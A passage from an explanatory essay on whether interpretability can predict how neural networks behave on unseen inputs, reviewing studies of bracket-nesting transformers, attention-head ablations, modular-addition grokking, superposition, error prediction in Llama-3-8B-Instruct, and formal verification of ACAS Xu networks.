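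The group trained models with one, two or three layers, two numbers of heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, using five random starting points and three random orders of the data. The models had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. The group trained each one on 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 symbols, going through the full set five times. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

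On the test strings, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%:

| Layers | Models | Score of 0% (counting) | Score of at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three models rejected every test string. Most two-layer and three-layer models fell between the two rules, and the three-layer models varied most.

The researchers also mapped the models, placing those that gave similar answers to individual test strings close together. Eighteen one-layer models, all scoring about 55%, formed a separate cluster. Their answers to the test strings were nearly identical and followed the first-symbol rule, which they used only on those strings. The rule would do badly on familiar strings, so these models must also contain other routines that produce the right answers there.

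All 18 came from the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count. Judging by the five saved versions of each, most one-layer models seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase early in training. The researchers think that weight decay then removes the first-symbol routine because it is unnecessary on familiar strings, and that without weight decay the routine can remain and determine the model's output on new strings.

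Weight decay also made two-layer models more consistent. At the strongest setting, all of them learned rules close to nesting. The number of heads made no significant difference.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, also often moved the score by more than 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Models that moved towards the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so their accuracy on those strings did not reflect the change.

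The architecture also mattered. The group trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and each rejected more than 60% of the test strings. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also describes LSTMs consistently learning the nesting rule and transformers learning a variety of rules.

### Reading the rule from familiar strings

To predict a model's rule without using any test strings, the researchers looked for what they call hierarchical heads. They consider familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions, and measure attention at the final marker. A head is hierarchical if its attention follows one of two patterns on at least 80% of these strings:

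- A violation-detecting head attends more to violations than to other positions.
- A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and more to the other positions if it is not.

For example, the string `())(((` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A violation-detecting head would favour the third symbol, while a sign-matching head would favour the other five, because the last symbol is not a violation. Both types track depth, although a model could classify every familiar string correctly without doing so.

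Such a head was a good sign of nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. The head was not necessary, though, since only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had one. The others may have used something like the equal-weight method described above.

Part of this success could come from the training settings, because two-layer models tend towards nesting regardless of their heads. The researchers so also compared models with the same number of layers and weight decay. In every multilayer setting where the models' behaviour varied, at least half of the models without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

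They then tested the predictor on models that had not been used to fit it. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. "Attention statistics" are five simple measurements for each head, such as its largest weight and how much weight falls on the last tenth of the string. "Training settings" are the numbers of layers and heads and the weight decay.

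| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models from an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how a model was trained, and has tested other models trained the same way, gains little from looking inside it. But for a new combination of depth and weight decay, the training settings are almost useless, while the attention patterns still help.

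The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads even though they don't refer to depth. A person can understand what a hierarchical head does, which is a reason to prefer it, but the figures don't show that this understanding improves the prediction.

### Seventy-nine models that form questions

The group examined 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions, to see whether the approach extends beyond parentheses. Each had six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters. They essentially differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

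A model can turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into the question "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because here both are the same "does". The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

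All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. The researchers searched the first three layers of each model for an attention head that, just before the model begins the question, puts more than 0.2 of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 models. Of these 59, 76% tended to follow the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that followed this rule had such a head.

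Those percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule, including about 45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. The difference is real, but predicting each model's rule from whether it has the head would be right for 57 models, while always predicting the main-clause rule would be right for 53.

It is somewhat surprising that the head predicts anything, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in familiar sentences. A head that attends to it there could also belong to a model that uses the other rule. The hierarchical heads in the parentheses models were less ambiguous because their definition distinguishes positions by depth.

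### Disabling the heads

A head that predicts nesting might also help produce it. The usual test is ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring how its behaviour changes. The researchers replaced the attention weights of every head in a model with equal weights and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Ablation lowered the score in models whose heads detected violations on the test strings, as expected if these heads help with nesting, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Although both types of head were about equally good signs of nesting, the sign-matching heads appear to have hindered it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same result in a weaker form, as did replacing each head's weights with their average over the test strings.

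The definition of a sign-matching head suggests one possible reason. Every test string ends at depth zero, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends mainly to positions without violations, although only the violations show that the nesting is wrong. Equal weights give the violations a larger share of the attention. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that these heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

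The result needs care because it concerns heads classified by their behaviour on the test strings, and about a quarter of the heads of one type changed role between familiar and new strings. When the researchers classified heads on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, disabling either type tended to lower the score. Disabling every head at once also can't show which one is responsible, since hierarchical heads may often occur alongside others that matter more.

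Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, and across models its effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on new ones (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings might therefore have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant. The group suspects that models contain backup routines that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. Counting is one plausible backup, since it needs only equal weights and gives the right answer on every familiar string.

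In the question-forming models, ablation had almost no effect. Disabling the relevant heads in the 59 models changed the average score by +0.2 or −0.7 percentage points, depending on the method, and neither change was statistically significant. All 59 models still scored perfectly on familiar sentences. These heads predicted the rule to some extent but did not measurably help or hinder it, so the researchers treat the reversal in the parentheses models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

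### Prediction without a causal explanation

The group concludes that a pattern can help predict a network's behaviour even if it does not cause that behaviour. The network's hidden activity may carry traces of the rule it has learned without being part of how it applies that rule. The group compares its method to twin studies in genetics, which draw conclusions from natural variation between people instead of altering their genes.

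The researchers could link hierarchical heads to nesting because they had many models whose behaviour on new strings they could check. Someone with a single large model would have to train many more to make this kind of prediction, which would be very expensive. The link also weakens as models differ more from those used to establish it, as the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen settings shows.

The group describes the work as a proof of concept in a synthetic setting. They expect that random variation and individual heads may matter less in larger models, and that both are harder to study there.

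A causal explanation that fits a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can make the model look worse or better on new inputs than it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types. To explain how an attention head chooses where to attend, they reduced the vectors it uses to compute its scores to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar ones, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Another simplification, which put all of a head's weight on the highest-scoring position, made the model do slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

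*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable conclusion about causal methods. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion parameters, would answer each prompt correctly. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model stores the intermediate results it uses for this. Huang and colleagues copied such a result from a new prompt into the model's processing of a prompt it had answered correctly, then checked whether the output changed as it should if the model were using its known method.

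When the prompts used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, this test scored 0.86 at separating correct from incorrect answers. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model's own confidence scored 0.63. Across ten such changes, covering five tasks, the test did best in eight.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The parentheses models are a counterexample to the general claim, but there the task was to predict which rule each of many models had learned, whereas Huang and colleagues predict whether a single model will answer a particular prompt correctly. Even in their study, some features in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of correctness. Their method also requires knowing how the model solves the task. It did no better than the model's confidence on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects,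 where that knowledge was very incomplete.

Two studies of image classifiers support the idea that internal measurements can predict how a network will handle unfamiliar data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied the second-to-last layer, whose activity the last layer turns into class scores. They treated each class's activity as a cloud of points and measured its shape using only familiar images. Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions tended to have features that were less useful for recognising new classes, even among networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar images. Chou and colleagues compare such measurements to blood pressure and cholesterol, which helped doctors anticipate disease before anyone understood the mechanisms.

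In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) instead compared circuits, the small parts of a network that produce its answer for each class. Models whose circuits stayed similar across different styles of image, and remained distinct between classes, were usually more accurate on a new style. Across 48 models, the ranking by this measure correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activity alone. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking approaches the correct one as they sample more styles. But the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which is most of what one would want to prove, and they support this assumption mainly with empirical evidence.

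Tools for reading the activity of large language models did less well in a recent test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with access to these tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript.

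## From unseen inputs to the case for interpretability

Interpretability has had mixed results so far, so its practical value is uncertain, but the reason for wanting it is easier to defend. In use, a network will receive kinds of input that were not in its training data. The training data do not determine how it will behave on them, and testing it on held-out data of the same kind as the training data cannot show this. The network's weights already determine that behaviour, so someone who understood the weights could predict it.

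The claim about training data is weaker once we know how training works. Anyone who knows that a network has ReLU units can predict straight tails without seeing its weights. But they can't predict the slope of the tails from this alone, and they couldn't have predicted which rule each of the 270 parentheses models would follow. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem: "Two models may achieve identical behavior while relying on radically different internal mechanisms."

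The limits of held-out tests matter less if someone can label a few examples from outside the training region, so the argument for interpretability is strongest for inputs that nobody anticipated. How common these are depends on the application. A controller that accepts five measurements within fixed limits may never receive an input from outside its training region, but users of a language model can type anything. Huang and colleagues say this is why behavioural testing "usually cannot be comprehensive".

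A network's weights determine its output, but people may still be unable to work that output out. (Language models usually choose each word at random, but the weights determine the probabilities.) Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, though, a short sum over the weights gives the slope of each tail. It is an open question whether larger networks allow anything similar.

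### Why not just run the network?

Anyone who has a network's weights can also run it and see what it does. For a network with one input, this is a good objection to studying the weights, because a plot of the outputs for 1,000 inputs between −100 and 100 shows both tails.

As the number of inputs grows, there are soon too many cases to test them all. A network that takes black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 inputs with two possible values each, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pictures. A computer that ran the network on a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to finish. Most of the pictures are meaningless, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter, so we can't test only those.

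Random samples give a good estimate of average behaviour but easily miss rare failures. Suppose a network fails badly on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing every failure, and it takes about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures also assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on estimating quantities without proof, describes the standard approach as poor at estimating low-probability risks and at "predicting the behavior of a system on novel input distributions".

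An output also does not show whether it is right. The ReLU network's prediction of 290 mm of settlement was clearly wrong only to someone who knew the true curve. Studying the weights can at best reveal the rule that produces the answers, not which answers are right. But a person may be able to judge one rule when they could not judge millions of separate answers.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known small network for which researchers have recovered such a rule does addition modulo 113, where the count restarts from zero on reaching 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. A lookup table of the training answers would fit the training pairs perfectly but have no answers for the other 8,900 or so.

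The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU hidden units. It received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 60 lies between 59 and 61. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

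Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds a and b:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle, and does the same for b. The frequency is w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the two positions into that of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), computed from the position of the sum and the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) stored in its output weights.
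4. It adds up the scores for several values of k. The answer with the highest total wins.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the correct c. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn and end almost where they began. An answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score 2.59.

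Since the score depends only on a + b − c, the method gives the right answer for every pair, including pairs that were not in the training data. The argument for interpretability is that understanding a network lets us draw conclusions like this about unseen inputs. This network also learned sine and cosine features on its own, whereas someone had to supply them in the earlier experiments with a sine curve.

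### How well the description fits

The evidence for this description comes from the weights, the activity and the effects of removing parts of the network:

- The vectors that represent the numbers contain only six frequencies of any notable size, and later parts of the network use five of them.
- The weights from the hidden units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. What remains has less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.
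- A single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 hidden units.
- A weighted sum of five cosines of the form in step 3 explains 95% of the variation in the scores.

The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten patterns from the hidden activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

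The remaining 5% of the variation could in principle hide errors on particular pairs, but that does not matter here because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs. This makes the example a good test of an explanation, but it also means nobody needs the explanation to find out what this network does. The unseen pairs are random gaps in a table, so an ordinary held-out test covers them. The example also has no tail, because the network cannot receive 113 or any larger number.

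### What changed before the accuracy did

The weights were more informative than the test results during training. A memorised table spreads over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones does it little harm, while the circular method depends entirely on them. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the scores, and the training loss with those five removed.

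| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first period, the network memorised the training pairs. In the second, it came to rely on the circular method for those same pairs, although its training and test losses did not change. In the third, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped. The sum of the squared weights fell during the second period and more sharply during the third, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised to the test pairs.

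For thousands of passes, then, examining the weights could have distinguished a network that was only memorising from one that was learning the rule, when even a test on unseen pairs could not. But the measures require knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when such a jump will occur, and they say that the analysis requires a lot of manual work. Their measures also apply only to small networks on this kind of task.

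### Different networks, different circles

Later work has questioned how general the circular method is. Friedman and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which small networks trained on modular addition learned several qualitatively different algorithms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can be enough to produce a different mechanism. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer transformers do. The paper proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers these variants.

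The variants all predict correct sums on unseen pairs, so they can count as one method if that is the only question. But they could differ in how they respond to damage or further training, and predicting those responses requires knowing the details of the particular network.

Other researchers have extended the analysis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies a generalised version to other operations, including the combination of permutations, where there is no simple circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies arise in a fully connected network through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network come to dominate because their random starting weights are favourable. The exact approach may not work for some other modular operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*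 (2024) notes that not every operation has a known formula to look for, and uses summary measures of the frequencies instead.

### Examples stored as features

Modular addition is unusual in having an exact rule. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in a network that had no such rule to learn (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten were nonzero. The network had to compress each list into two numbers and then reconstruct it.

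Two numbers define a point in the plane, so the researchers could plot what the network had learned. With few training examples, the network stored the examples themselves, placing each at its own corner of a regular polygon, while the positions of the features looked disorderly. With many examples, it stored features instead, arranging five of the 10,000 in a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest.

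Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how much of the plane was dedicated to each example or feature. For an arrow from the centre to a corner, the measure is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the arrows onto its direction. If T arrows have equal length and even spacing, this sum is T/2 times the squared length, so each arrow scores 2/T. With 20 memorised examples, each should score 0.1. Each of five features in a perfect pentagon would score 0.4, but the measured scores were somewhat lower because the thousands of ignored features still took up a little of the plane.

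Between the two extremes, the test loss rose before it fell as the amount of training data increased. This is a form of double descent, and it occurred without label noise. Two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable, and this error acts as noise.

The study includes replications by two outside researchers. Adam Jermyn found the same stages, but his networks needed about 20,000 examples to store features, compared with 5,000 in the original. Neither side could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with fewer features and other loss functions. Jermyn also found that changing the weight decay did not affect when networks began storing features. This happened when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, although the pattern was less clean when the network compressed its input into more than two numbers.

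He also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network gave that example its own corner alongside four ordinary features, so memorisation and general features can coexist. A test of average error could easily miss one memorised example, while a drawing of the plane shows it immediately. Such drawings work only because there are two dimensions, and Henighan and colleagues chose the task to make the effect as strong as possible. They call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

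### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang and colleagues' work on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is closer to practical use. They compared the test described earlier, which copies an intermediate result from one prompt into another, with the model's confidence and with a probe. The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the activity at the last word of the prompt.

The table shows two of their tasks. One is the price task with the lira sign. In the other, the model works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and the unfamiliar prompts use names from another language. Guessing would score 0.5.

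| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, lira sign | Names, familiar | Names, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last word | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Copied intermediate result | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar price prompts. On prompts with the lira sign, it lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the copying method lost little. A probe can use any pattern that accompanies errors in its training data, even one that doesn't hold elsewhere, so it has the same weakness as the network it monitors. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods on the shifted tests.

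The method cannot show beforehand which prompts will cause trouble, which is the kind of forecast interpretability is supposed to provide. It has to run the model several times on each new prompt, and can then flag an answer as doubtful. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but with the lira sign the model was still right 91% of the time. At that accuracy, if the method caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 25% of the correct answers, about three quarters of the flagged answers would be correct.

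### Explanations that stop at the edge of the data

An explanation checked only on familiar inputs has the same problem as the network, because many explanations can fit the familiar behaviour and disagree on other inputs. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A hidden unit that is active for all of them might represent "doctor" or "male". Researchers can tell which only by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another profession.

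The simplified bracket models of Friedman and colleagues failed in this way on new bracket structures. Their analysis suggests that this happened because the few dimensions left after simplification recorded coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, while the model needed finer distinctions on unfamiliar strings.

They found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head involved in repeating a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying only that head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than in training, so not every change in the input causes the failure.

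An explanation of a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can also miss a whole routine. Some of the parentheses models, for example, have a first-symbol rule that *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes as a probable "vestigial circuit".

Larger models add further difficulties. A popular tool for studying them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, which researchers then try to label. Lee and colleagues review several problems with it:

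- A feature linked to refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.
- Pushing a model's activity towards a feature changes its behaviour as intended on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others.
- Autoencoders often failed to detect spurious correlations when the data differed from those in training.

They also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the claim that the features depend on the autoencoder's training data. That paper's title, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, suggests a more serious problem.

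Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

One remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs when building the explanation, which Friedman and colleagues think would help in some cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, proposes finding the internal activity that responds to out-of-distribution inputs and making the network rely on the parts that work on them. Both ideas require a sample of the unfamiliar inputs. The network can also be tested directly on that sample, so the explanation is most useful if it also holds for inputs outside it.

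### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification avoids this dependence on samples. It takes a region of inputs and a statement about the output, and either proves that the statement holds for every input in the region or searches for a counterexample.

The three-unit ReLU network from the beginning shows how this works. Suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 5 for any x between 0 and 2. Unit 3 is off in this range, so the output is 1 + 2·(unit 1) − 1.5·(unit 2). A quick method bounds each unit separately. Unit 1 lies between 1 and 3 and unit 2 between 0 and 2, so the output is at most 1 + 2 × 3 − 1.5 × 0 = 7. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because it combines unit 1's value at x = 2 with unit 2's value at x = 0.

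Splitting the region at the breakpoint of unit 2 solves the problem:

- For x from 0 to 1, unit 2 is off and the output is 3 + 2x, which is at most 5.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on and the output is 6 − x, which is again at most 5.

The two cases cover infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to interpret what the units represent. But each unit that can be on or off within the region may double the number of cases.

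The standard test for such methods is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, so its units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable on/off combinations.

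*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by splitting a unit into two cases only when the proof required it. The researchers proved, for example, that many of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs for which a network violated another desired property. Some proofs took hours, and the paper showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly.

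Newer verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting and can handle much larger image classifiers. They typically prove that no tiny change to an image's pixels will change the predicted class. Such a proof covers far more images than any test could, but they all look almost identical to the original. The unfamiliar inputs in this argument can look quite different.

Verification also needs a precise statement of what the network should do. For ACAS Xu, "another aircraft is straight ahead" can be written as ranges for five numbers, but nobody can write "the picture contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Verification is the better tool for ACAS Xu because it can guarantee that a property holds, while an explanation only gives reason to expect it. Interpretability is more useful when the user does not know which property to check. For example, it can reveal that a model follows the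 first-symbol rule, a fault that no one had thought to rule out.

### Estimates between proof and explanation

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, are looking for a method that needs neither a proof nor a human who understands the network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* questions whether all models work in a way that people can understand. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe the method they seek as a generalised proof checker, which would accept arguments that fall short of proof and return a best estimate.

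One example from Christiano and colleagues is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable estimate for each is 4.5, which gives 90 for the sum. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum of 78. For a neural network, the quantity to estimate might be the probability of a dangerous output. Christiano and colleagues do not yet have a general method, and they show that one natural way of combining several arguments into a single estimate is computationally intractable even in a simple problem.

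A narrower version already works. The average output of the three-unit network can be calculated without running it on any input, if x follows a standard normal distribution. A ReLU unit with input weight w and constant b has an average output of b·Φ(b/|w|) + |w|·φ(b/|w|), where φ here is the height of the normal curve. This gives 1.083, 0.167 and 0.008 for the three units, so the average output of the network is

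1 + 2 × 1.083 − 1.5 × 0.167 + 0.008 = 2.92

An estimate from random inputs would need about 18,000 of them to have a typical error of 0.01.

With more layers, the inputs to later units no longer follow a normal distribution, and the calculation becomes approximate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that carries the averages, the correlations and some finer measures of the distribution's shape from layer to layer. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the compute. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, and ordinary tests do worst on rare events.

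However, these networks had random weights. Training introduces the structure we want to know about, and the approximations may not hold for trained networks. The method also averages over a distribution of inputs that someone has to specify exactly. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is possible for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, but nobody can write down such a distribution for everything people will type into a language model.
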